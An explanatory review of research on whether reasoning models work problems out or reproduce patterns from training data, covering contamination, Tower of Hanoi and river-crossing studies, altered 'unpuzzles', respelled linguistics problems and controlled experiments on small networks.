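# Testing whether reasoning models solve problems or match patterns from their training data

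## The question and three ways of testing it

A large language model is a program that learns from text to produce text. A reasoning model is a language model that has also been trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Reasoning models do well at mathematics, logic puzzles and programming. In 2025 two of them solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Researchers disagree about how such models reach their answers. A model may work an answer out, or it may reproduce something common in its training data, and the correct answer looks the same either way. *MemoReason* (2026), which presents a test for the influence of memory on reasoning, states that the split between abstract reasoning, pattern matching and remembered facts "remains an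 open question".

Reading the training data would settle many cases, but outsiders can seldom read it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by Stanford researchers and their colleagues, scores AI developers out of 100 for openness. The average fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. European law now requires a public summary of each general-purpose model's training data, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, grades these summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives the summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The group could find no summary for 46 models that it thinks need one. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named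 the websites it crawled, and that most cited Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version. Outsiders therefore cannot look up whether a given puzzle was in these companies' training text.

The answer matters because it helps show whether a test score predicts how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations. Pre-release tests already predict real-world usefulness and risk poorly, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap".

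### From training text to written reasoning

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, they feed a huge amount of text to a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. The network has to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. The finished network doesn't contain a library of documents, but its weights can preserve some documents well enough for the network to reproduce them word for word.

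In post-training, developers refine the network. They may give it worked examples to imitate or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics, a simple program can give a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it does not. Developers usually use this kind of training to produce reasoning models. The intermediate steps that the model writes are called its written reasoning, or chain of thought.

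The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without written reasoning answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and chose the coffee bean.

A model can reproduce a full solution from memory, not only an answer, so written reasoning alone doesn't show that it worked the problem out. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, only the opening words of a problem from MATH-500, a public set of 500 mathematics problems: "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the question verbatim (whether 2 to the power 24 is a perfect nth power), wrote out a full solution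 and gave the correct answer, 7.

### Memorisation, contamination and unfamiliar cases

Memorisation means storing particular training examples or answers so that the model can reproduce them. The strictest test, which *FictionalQA* (2025) uses, gives the model the beginning of a training text and checks whether it produces the rest exactly. But exact reproduction alone is weak evidence of memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a capable model will also repeat any text that a user pastes in and asks it to repeat.

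A more careful definition asks what difference the training example made. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates one from earlier work, under the name counterfactual memorisation:

mem(x) = E[L(A(S), x)] − E[L(A(S′), x)]

Here x is the example, S is a random training set that includes x, and S′ is one that leaves it out. A(S) is the model that results from training on S, L measures its accuracy on x, and E is the average over many such training runs. Suppose that models trained on a certain riddle answer it correctly 90% of the time, and models trained without it do so 20% of the time. The riddle's score is 0.7, and most of the success comes from exposure. For the sequence "2, 4, 6, 8", both figures would be close to 100% and the score close to zero, even if it appeared in the training text a thousand times. Measuring the score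 requires training many models with and without the example, which is too expensive for anyone to do with a leading model.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. To look for it, Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. From that alone, it reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, were 3.8% and 2.4%, so the missing words were not easy to guess. On a test published after Qwen was trained, its figures fell to 0% and 2%.

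Contamination can also make a model's reasoning appear to improve. In the same study, reinforcement learning with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500. If the model's mathematical ability had explained the gain, random rewards should also have helped on new problems. But on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced a reliable improvement.

Larger models have the same problem. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was abandoning a leading test of software repair. Every frontier model that it checked could reproduce, for at least some tasks, either the original human fix or details of the problem statement word for word. Filtering out exact copies would not be enough, because standard filters miss training items that match a test item in content but not in wording. In *Soft Contamination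 Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found that training on such items raised scores on other questions from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. The models had gained more than the recall of one answer, but much less than a general skill.

A case is out of distribution when it differs from the training data in some respect, which needs to be stated each time. For a network trained on four-digit sums, a five-digit sum is unfamiliar only in length. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) defines memorisation as good performance on familiar cases and generalisation as good performance on unfamiliar ones, and uses the ratio of the two as its measure. The ratio is useful, but the label "memorisation" is more doubtful, because a model that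 worked out every answer would also do well on familiar cases.

### Four ways to a correct answer

A model can answer a question in ways that fall between recall and reasoning. Suppose someone asks a model for 37 × 48 and it answers 1,776.

It may have recalled that answer, because the line "37 × 48 = 1776" stood in its training data.

A model that correctly answers 37 × 48 may have substituted familiar fragments. Perhaps its training data contained "thirty-seven × 48 = 1776", along with many other calculations in which "thirty-seven" and "37" gave the same result, so the model could treat them as interchangeable. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines pattern matching as this kind of substitution, and calls the set of questions that can be answered this way the coverage of the data. The survey *Beyond the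 Black Box* (2026) describes the idea more loosely, as models patching together memories from training texts that partly overlap.

A model that correctly multiplies 37 by 48 may have applied a learned procedure: 37 × 40 is 1,480, 37 × 8 is 296, and the total is 1,776. The same steps work for numbers that never appeared in training. For this reason, Chang and colleagues don't count two abilities as pattern matching. One is using a property that holds for every input, such as the fact that the order of multiplication doesn't change the result. The other is reusing a single operation at different points in a problem.

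The model may instead have searched for the answer. If the question is reversed to ask for two whole numbers between 30 and 50 whose product is 1,776, a model with no ready method has to propose pairs, multiply them and discard the failures until it reaches 37 and 48. Search uses procedures (here, multiplication), but training has not fixed which candidate to try next. The distinction between search and procedure is not sharp, since a model that has learned to factorise numbers has a procedure for this question too.

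One model may do all four. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that language models contain a hierarchy of mechanisms, from verbatim fragments to compact general rules, and that researchers should ask which of them handles a given task. Two of them can even operate on the same question. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small network on four-digit additions, with false answers for 5% of them, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the true sum is 5485). Early in training, the network produced the true sums even for these items. Later it memorised the false answers, while still adding new pairs correctly. The researchers read out the first digit of the answer from the network's intermediate layers. On the false items, the true digit appeared about half the time at one layer, and by the last layer the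 memorised digit had replaced it on almost all of them. The experiment shows that recall and calculation can coexist, but the network had only four layers, so it doesn't show how often they do in large models.

People also combine recall and reasoning. A chess player recalls the opening moves from study but has to think once the game leaves known positions. Relying on a pattern works when the pattern fits, but can cause errors when it doesn't. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine models averaged 84.9% on genuine riddles but 50.7% on plain questions written in the form of riddles. The familiar format prompted an inventive approach where a literal one would have worked. A model can therefore fail an altered question because it applied the wrong method, even if it also has the right one.

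### Chollet's argument about skill and experience

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet made the best-known argument that a high score cannot settle the question. AI researchers usually measure intelligence by skill at particular tasks, such as board games or video games. But skill depends on the system's ability to generalise, the knowledge its designers built in, and the experience it has had. With unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, experimenters can produce as much skill as they like, which hides how well the system generalises. A test of intelligence must therefore control for prior knowledge and experience. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it started with.

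The philosopher Ned Block imagined the extreme case in 1981. As Beckmann and Queloz recount, his "Blockhead" mimics intelligence by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Nobody could build such a table for chess, which has around 10^43 legal positions by an estimate that Pleiss and colleagues cite, but a player could use a table of well-known openings for the first few moves.

Chollet's argument is about intelligence. Skill gained from training data can still be useful, and it may be all that anyone needs for work that resembles that data. The greater practical difficulty is that experimenters cannot equalize the experience that people and language models bring to a test. A person comes to a new game with years of experience of objects, goals and counting, while a language model has been trained on much of the public internet. When the training data is secret, experimenters cannot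 even measure the model's prior experience.

### Three kinds of test

Researchers approximate the missing control in three ways. Some sort questions by how much the training data helps with them, then check whether accuracy is higher where it helps more. For this they need training data that they made themselves or that a developer has published, or a stand-in such as a database of chess games.

Others test models on freshly generated puzzles, games with invented rules and problems whose solutions nobody had published, none of which the training data can contain. In ARC-AGI-3, a recent example of such games, players must discover the rules for themselves. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for using families of problems that grow more complex while requiring the same skill. It argues that a single accuracy figure mixes language understanding,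 memorisation, shortcuts and reasoning.

A third group of researchers inspects the computation inside the network. They train a probe, a simple classifier that reads particular information from the network's internal activity. They also use patching, which means replacing part of that activity during a run to test whether that part causes the output. They often want to find a circuit, a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation.

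The four accounts predict different results, though not everywhere:

| Account of a correct answer | Success and training-data coverage | Unseen games and problems | Internal computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of that answer | Success only on items in the data, or close copies | Failure | A stored answer that needs no intermediate results |
| Substitution of familiar fragments | Success inside coverage, chance level outside it | Success only where familiar fragments make up the new item | Interchangeable fragments share a representation, inside coverage only |
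| Learned procedure | Little effect of coverage at equal difficulty | Success where a known procedure fits the rules | Intermediate results that cause the answer, on unfamiliar inputs too |
| Search for a new solution | Little effect of coverage at equal difficulty | Success possible under new rules, at the cost of more steps | Several candidates under comparison, in the network or in the written reasoning |

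A coverage test can distinguish recall from substitution by using questions that are absent from the training data but can be answered by substitution. A wholly new game can't distinguish them because both predict failure there. Learned procedure and search both predict that coverage matters little, so distinguishing them requires a game with new rules.

Substitution and procedure are the hardest pair to tell apart, because both can succeed on a new question made of familiar parts and both can leave intermediate results inside the network. Chang and colleagues trained networks on tasks built from random tables, where substitution was the main route to an unseen answer. Fragments with the same intermediate result still formed tight clusters in the networks' internal activity, and those clusters helped cause the output. An intermediate result is therefore poor evidence of a general procedure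 unless it is also found outside coverage.

Recall does not always produce the clear pattern shown in the table either. In a second experiment, Du and colleagues used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" and again taught the network some false answers. When they erased the mentor's identity from the network's internal activity, the memorised false answers also became less likely, even though recalling a stored answer does not require identifying the mentor.

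Differences in difficulty complicate all of these tests. A model that follows a correct procedure with a 2% chance of error at each step will finish a 50-step problem without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.98 to the power 50). Wu and colleagues observed a similar decline in Qwen2.5, whose accuracy on generated arithmetic that it could not have memorised fell steadily as the number of steps rose. A drop on longer or rarer problems is evidence of pattern matching only if the experimenters have ruled out that the problems were simply harder.

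## Well-known puzzles made longer, altered or disguised

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from Apple, made four familiar kinds of puzzle longer until reasoning models failed. The researchers chose puzzles because they distrusted the usual mathematics tests. Models scored lower on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants scored higher on the 2025 one. This suggested that the models' training data had included questions from the 2024 edition. With a puzzle, experimenters can state all the rules in the prompt and change the size without changing the rules.

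In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves. Checker Jumping starts with n red and n blue checkers at opposite ends of a row, with one empty space between them. The two colours must swap places by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour, which takes (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks. Solution lengths for these last two puzzles grow roughly in proportion to the number of people or blocks.

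For each puzzle, the researchers wrote a program that carried out the model's moves one at a time, recorded the first illegal one and checked the final position. A single wrong move made the answer wrong. They collected 25 answers at each puzzle size from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without written reasoning, and from DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. All these models were out by February 2025.

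On small puzzles, models without written reasoning did as well as or better than the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero. On Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks. Near the collapse, the reasoning models also wrote shorter reasoning, although they had mostly used far less than their token limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities".

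### Thirty-one moves against eleven

Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks, which takes 31 moves. With 10 disks it failed, but typically only after about 100 correct moves. It also failed River Crossing with 3 pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and made its first illegal move as early as the fourth move. The length of the solution therefore doesn't explain why it failed River Crossing.

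Shojaee and colleagues guessed that larger river-crossing puzzles are scarcer on the web, so few of them appeared in the models' training data. If so, Claude succeeded at the Tower of Hanoi because the puzzle was familiar, and the difference between its results on the two puzzles is evidence of pattern matching. But the researchers did not count examples of either puzzle. Others have measured such frequencies for models whose developers published the training data, though Anthropic has not published Claude's.

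The two puzzles also differ in how much search they require. A simple rule solves Tower of Hanoi at any size without search: on every odd-numbered move, the solver shifts the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and on every even-numbered move, makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. Lawsen (2025) makes the same point in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment on Apple's paper, noting that the puzzle takes many moves but each needs almost no thought. In the river crossing, a solver without a ready method has to try crossings and abandon those that don't lead to a solution.

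Shojaee and colleagues reply that the river puzzle has far less to search, and it does. Six people and a boat, each on one of two banks, can form at most 2^7 = 128 positions, whereas 8 disks on three pegs can form 3^8 = 6,561. But a solver that knows the rule for the disks ignores nearly all of those positions, so the comparison is weak evidence of which puzzle is harder for a model that has learned the rule.

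Claude's written reasoning suggests another cause of failure, which is misjudging the rule about agents. In a crossing with two pairs, Claude sent both actors over and left both agents behind. The researchers marked its response as a false alarm because the position broke no rule. A model that makes this mistake will fail no matter how many solved examples it has seen.

### Impossible crossings and long answers

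The acknowledgments in Lawsen's comment credit Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, with most of the writing. Lawsen later said that the comment was meant as "obvious satire" and that it turned out to be indistinguishable from work that people submit in earnest (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). Some of the comment's criticisms are nevertheless correct.

A river crossing has a solution only if the boat holds at least four people or the number of pairs is at most 2k − 1, where k is the number of people the boat holds. With a three-person boat, the limit is five pairs. The first version of Apple's paper included puzzles with a three-person boat and more than five pairs, so it marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. The revised version leaves those puzzles out. The 11-move crossing has three pairs and a two-person boat, which is exactly at the limit (2 × 2 − 1 = 3),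 so it has a solution and the contrast with Tower of Hanoi still holds.

Lawsen also argued that long lists of moves strain a model's output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, the number of tokens needed grows as follows. The last column is illustrative and assumes that the model gets 0.27% of moves wrong at every size, which gives it an even chance of success at 8 disks.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
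|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 | 98% |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 0.002% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | effectively zero |

A 64,000-token limit leaves room for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one, and Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came much earlier, at 8 or 9 disks. Lawsen suggests that models choose to stop early, and quotes one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some failures, but in Apple's data the first error with 8 disks was usually an illegal move around move 40 or 50 of 255, rather than a list that broke off.

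*BEYONDBENCH* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates new puzzles and leaves out any whose shortest solution would exceed the model's output limit. For a model that can write 32,000 tokens, the Tower of Hanoi puzzles have at most 8 disks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 reasoning model from Google, still averaged only 56% on the hardest group of tasks, which includes Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and logic grids.

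Accuracy could collapse even in a model that knows the method, because small errors compound. In the table, the chance of a perfect list falls from 92% at 5 disks to 6% at 10. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests this explanation by asking models for only the first c moves of a 10-disk puzzle, with the disks labelled in random order to prevent word-for-word recall of a memorised list. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, following the curve predicted by the paper's model of accumulating small errors. However, a model could still take a familiar list and substitute the new labels.

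Errors also accumulate in more tedious tasks. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked models to count how often given words occur in a paragraph. OpenAI's o1 was almost perfect on paragraphs of 150 to 400 words. Longer paragraphs require no new method, but its accuracy fell below 40% when it had to count occurrences of three or more words in paragraphs of at least 2,000 words.

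Apple's researchers tried to rule out random slips by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, so that it always chose its most probable next token. It failed at 8 disks, where it had solved 18.2% of puzzles when choosing tokens randomly. The result excludes bad luck in choosing tokens but not accumulating errors, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

However, accumulated errors cannot explain the failures on the river crossing, because a model with the error rate in the table would complete an 11-move solution 97% of the time. They also do not explain the failures on Checker Jumping, where models collapsed at 24 moves.

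Apple's researchers also put a solution method into the prompt, and it hardly helped. For Tower of Hanoi they supplied the standard recursive procedure, so this result points to trouble with execution. For Checker Jumping they supplied only a general instruction to try every legal move and backtrack from dead ends, so the model still had to search for the solution. *LEAD* (2026) tests the same two puzzles with a cleaner design. Its prompt contains the optimal strategy, and the model has to write out the position after every move, so the experimenters can tell a badly chosen move from a failure to keep track of the pieces.

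If execution is the difficulty, a model should do better when it doesn't have to carry out the steps itself. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm figures. The models evidently had the procedure in some form, but they may have recalled it rather than worked it out. The program is a textbook exercise and, as Shojaee and colleagues point out, probably appeared in the training data many times.

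### Running the puzzles again

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both disputed puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 10 trials per setting. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position reached so far. The model failed consistently from about 8 disks even though no single answer was long, so output limits cannot fully explain the failures. However, the stepwise format adds a difficulty of its own, because the position alone does not show whether the smallest disk has just moved, which a solver needs to know to follow the simple rule.

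They also let two copies of the model take turns, and the pair struggled with as few as 4 disks. In most trials it made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. The copies seem to have had no consistent plan, since slips in carrying one out would not produce this pattern.

Results on River Crossing were very different when the researchers used only solvable versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a two-person boat, which can serve at most three pairs, or with a four-person boat, even with 100 pairs. The two-person cases included the 11-move crossing that Claude had failed. The hardest settings were a three-person boat with four pairs and especially with five.

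These results count against the simple form of the scarcity guess. Worked solutions for 100 pairs can hardly be more common on the web than solutions for five, yet the model solved the larger puzzle and often failed the smaller. The need for search better explains why the smaller puzzle was harder. With four places in the boat, two pairs can cross together and one pair can row back to fetch the next. Everyone travels with their own agent, so no rule is broken, and repeating the routine takes 100 pairs across in 99 trips out and 98 back. With five pairs and three places, very few sequences work, so the solver has to search for one.

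A weaker form of the guess could still be true. Gemini may know the ferrying routine from its training data, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also suspect that exposure to similar patterns matters, though they did not measure it either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a different model, and a lack of examples may explain why it failed and Gemini did not.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

Making a puzzle longer may also make it harder. Malek and colleagues instead took 97 well-known puzzles from the web and changed a few words or numbers in each so that the answer became obvious. They call the results "unpuzzles". A model that works out its answers should do better on them than on the originals.

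One of the original puzzles describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The solver must decide whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They cannot, because each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2. Adding 2 to a count has the same effect on its remainder after division by 3 as subtracting 1, so all three remainders shift together. They start as 1, 0 and 2, so they always remain different from each other. If all 45 chameleons had one colour, the counts would be 45, 0 and 0, and all three remainders would be 0.

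The unpuzzle changes 13 purple chameleons to 15. Now each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but it never mentioned this pairing. It reproduced the argument about remainders, found that the argument no longer ruled out an all-maroon island, and concluded that one was possible. But the absence of one obstacle doesn't prove that the goal can be reached. The researchers counted the answer as correct, so answers scored as correct can still rely on reasoning copied from the original puzzle. They found material inappropriately carried over from the original in 38 of o1's 97 solutions, and in 22 of those the model gave a wrong answer by repeating the old solution almost exactly.

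All ten models in this 2025 test did worse on the trivial versions. OpenAI's o3 fell from 87.6% to 74.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9%, and GPT-4o, an older model without written reasoning, from 75.3% to 19.6%.

These drops could still mean that the models cannot solve the easy problems. To check, the researchers wrote a third version of 64 of the puzzles, with the same logic as the unpuzzle but a new setting. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and when fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The solution is again to pair off the equal groups. A model that cannot find this solution should fail both easy versions, so a model that fails only the chameleon version is able to solve the problem but was misled by something about the familiar text.

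| Model | Original, % correct | Unpuzzle, % correct | Unpuzzle in a new setting, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no written reasoning | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

Every model did better in the new setting, by 5 to 19 percentage points, but two of the researchers' selection rules exaggerate the gap. They kept an unpuzzle only if large models tended to get it wrong. They also used o1 and a Gemini model to write the new settings, and kept a rewrite only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. For o3 the gap is 5 points, or about three puzzles out of 64, and on this subset it did no worse on the unpuzzles than on the originals. The evidence that resemblance to a well-known puzzle harms performance is strong for GPT-4o and weak for o3, the newest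 model in the group.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, October 2025) is a similar test, with 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Most of the eleven models tested were nearly perfect on the originals. On the variants, o3 got 59.7% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Five smaller open models scored between 22% and 50%. Written reasoning evidently helps, since o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 missed.

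*The Riddle Riddle*, the 2026 study described earlier, also tested recall directly by giving the nine models only the first 40% of each genuine riddle. The models completed up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Models that completed more riddles also solved more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This doesn't prove that recall produced the answers, because the study tested only nine models and stronger models may simply be better at both tasks.

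### Would a helpful reader correct the puzzle?

An altered puzzle can look like a misquotation of the original. People who type a famous riddle from memory often get a detail wrong, and a helpful reader answers the question they meant. If models do the same, their wrong answers are weak evidence about their reasoning.

Some altered puzzles are worded in a way that invites solvers to read them as the original. In a classic puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each pick a direction at random, and the solver must find the probability that they collide. The variant by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues states that all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction". The intended answer is zero, since they all walk the same way. But a pick with only one option isn't random, and one model wrote that it would interpret the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". It then gave the classic answer,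 3/4, as a person might well have done.

Other failures are harder to excuse as corrections of an apparent mistake. In another classic puzzle, a condemned man should choose the room of lions that have not eaten for three years, because they must be dead. The variant changes this to three days. One model's answer was still the lions, on the grounds that after three days without food they would be dead or too weak to be dangerous. The answer used the new number but justified the old choice with a false claim. In the chameleon puzzle, only a reader who remembered the original numbers could take the change for a mistake, since the new numbers, 15, 15 and 17, look no stranger than the original 13, 15 and 17.

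The new-setting versions remove both the familiar text and the appearance of misquotation, so they cannot show whether a model recalled the original answer or assumed that the user had misquoted the puzzle. An explicit instruction to follow the text as written could help separate the two. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried a prompt that forbade memorised solutions and "standard" interpretations that the text did not state. Accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 points on the five open models, and by roughly 10% on the closed ones. The prompt also told models to work step by step and check their answers, so at most part of that gain came from stopping models from assuming a misquotation. Even with the prompt, the best open model reached only 56.4%. Assumed misquotation explains some of the errors in these tests, but probably not most of them.

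### Familiar languages in unfamiliar spelling

Disguising a puzzle avoids the problem of misquotation, because it hides the original instead of altering it. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) disguises 82 problems from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem gives words or phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to work out the grammar and translate new ones. The problems require no knowledge of the language, but a model that already knows it can skip the reasoning.

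The researchers respelled the foreign words by exchanging letters, following rules that experts wrote for each problem to keep the grammar discoverable. In Turkish, for example, the suffix for "without" is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. A respelling may exchange one of these pairs of vowels for another, so *evsiz* ("homeless") becomes *ovsuz* and the suffix still matches the vowel before it. Splitting up a pair would make the pattern much harder to find and might remove it. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps still solved the problems.

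The best models scored about 0.59 on problems in their original spelling, where 1 means every answer was exactly right. After respelling, the highest score was 0.48, by GPT-5 (August 2025). Written reasoning still helped on the respelled problems, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.44 with it and 0.30 without it.

Strange spelling might simply be harder to read. Khouja and colleagues gave 172 people either an original or a respelled problem from a set of six fairly easy ones, and the respelling lowered their scores by 5.7%. Reasoning models lost 5.8% on the same six problems, so the respelling reveals no special weakness in these models on easy problems. The researchers also considered tokenisation, the splitting of text into the pieces a model reads, since unusual letter sequences might produce unhelpful pieces. They forced one multilingual model to read the words letter by letter, and its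 scores did not improve.

Scores fell more in languages the models knew better, dropping by 0.59 on the Japanese and Finnish problems and by 0.57 on the Italian one. At the two highest levels of difficulty, scores fell significantly more on problems in widely spoken languages than on problems in rare ones. The number of speakers is only a rough proxy for the amount of training text, but this pattern would be expected if the models were relying on prior knowledge of the language. GPT-4o demonstrated such reliance directly when it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh even after the researchers had removed the examples a solver needs.

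This use of training data differs from remembering the answer to a test question. Khouja and colleagues obtained five problems from the 2025 competition before they appeared online, and respelling lowered scores on these by a similar amount. The models could not have stored the answers, so scores must have fallen mainly because respelling kept the models from using their knowledge of the languages.

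Models that solved one disguised version of a question did not always solve another. GPT-5's score fell from 0.48 to 0.29 when the researchers counted only its worst result across the different spellings of each question. This drop reflects both inconsistent reasoning and the same kind of small errors that accumulate in Tower of Hanoi. A solver that reliably applied the right grammar would have lost little, but even occasional slips make the worst of several attempts lower than the average.

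## Small models trained on data that the experimenters control

Shojaee and colleagues could only guess how often river-crossing puzzles appeared in Claude's training data. Researchers who train a small network from scratch on artificial data write every example themselves, so they know which questions the network has seen, which it could answer by recombining what it has seen, and which require more than recombination. However, these networks and tasks are far simpler than the ones people care about.

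### Swapping fragments that behave alike

Chang and colleagues used this control to define pattern matching exactly. Two fragments that can fill the same place in a question are functionally equivalent if the training data contains at least k pairs of examples that differ only in those fragments, and the two examples in every such pair have the same answer. A larger k means that more evidence is needed to treat fragments as equivalent. Coverage is the set of all questions reachable from a training example through a chain of swaps between functionally equivalent fragments. Under this definition, pattern matching gives reliable answers only to questions within coverage.

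Suppose that each question consists of three letters, x1, x2 and x3. A hidden table, f1, turns the first two letters into a middle letter. Another hidden table, f2, combines the middle letter with x3 to give the answer, so the answer is f2(f1(x1, x2), x3). The network never sees the middle letter. It trains on four examples:

| Question | Middle letter (hidden) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A B A | E | D |
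| C D A | E | D |
| A B B | E | F |
| B C C | E | A |

The network was trained on ABA and CDA, and the answer to both is D. With k = 1, this makes AB and CD equivalent. The new question CDB is inside coverage because replacing CD with AB gives ABB, which the network was also trained on. The answer to CDB is therefore the same as the answer to ABB, which is F.

The question BCB is outside coverage. Its middle letter is also E, so the correct answer is again F, and the training examples have used both of the table entries it needs. But BC never appeared before the same final letter as AB or CD, so nothing in the data shows that BC can replace them. One more example, BCA with the answer D, would show that it can. If k were 2, CDB would also be outside coverage, because AB and CD share only one context.

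### Random tables with 50 symbols

Chang and colleagues ran the experiment with 50 symbols and filled both tables at random. They kept 30% of each table's entries out of the training data, which left about 61,000 possible questions, and drew 10,000 of these as training examples. The network used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and its 96 million weights started at random values.

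The researchers then sorted new questions by the largest k at which each stayed inside coverage. Accuracy rose with k, and the network learned to answer questions with strong evidence (high k) much earlier in training than those with weak evidence. On questions that needed one of the missing table entries, accuracy stayed at about 1 in 50, the rate for random guessing, however long training continued.

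That failure was inevitable, because the entries of a random table are independent of each other and no learner could have done better than 1 in 50. The results inside coverage are more informative, because the network could have failed or succeeded there. A single shared context was too little evidence in practice. With 5,000 training examples, every new question built from familiar entries was already inside coverage at k = 1, but networks needed about 20,000 examples to answer nearly all of them correctly.

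Chang and colleagues also proved that a learner that can only match patterns needs a number of training examples that grows roughly as n^c, where n is the number of symbols and c = 2.5 − 0.5/k. For k = 2 the exponent is 2.25, so doubling the number of symbols multiplies the data required by nearly five. In trained networks, they measured an exponent of 2.26. It barely changed between networks with 68 million and 1.5 billion weights, so using a larger network did not remove the growing need for data. For questions with three steps instead of two, the measured exponent was 2.58.

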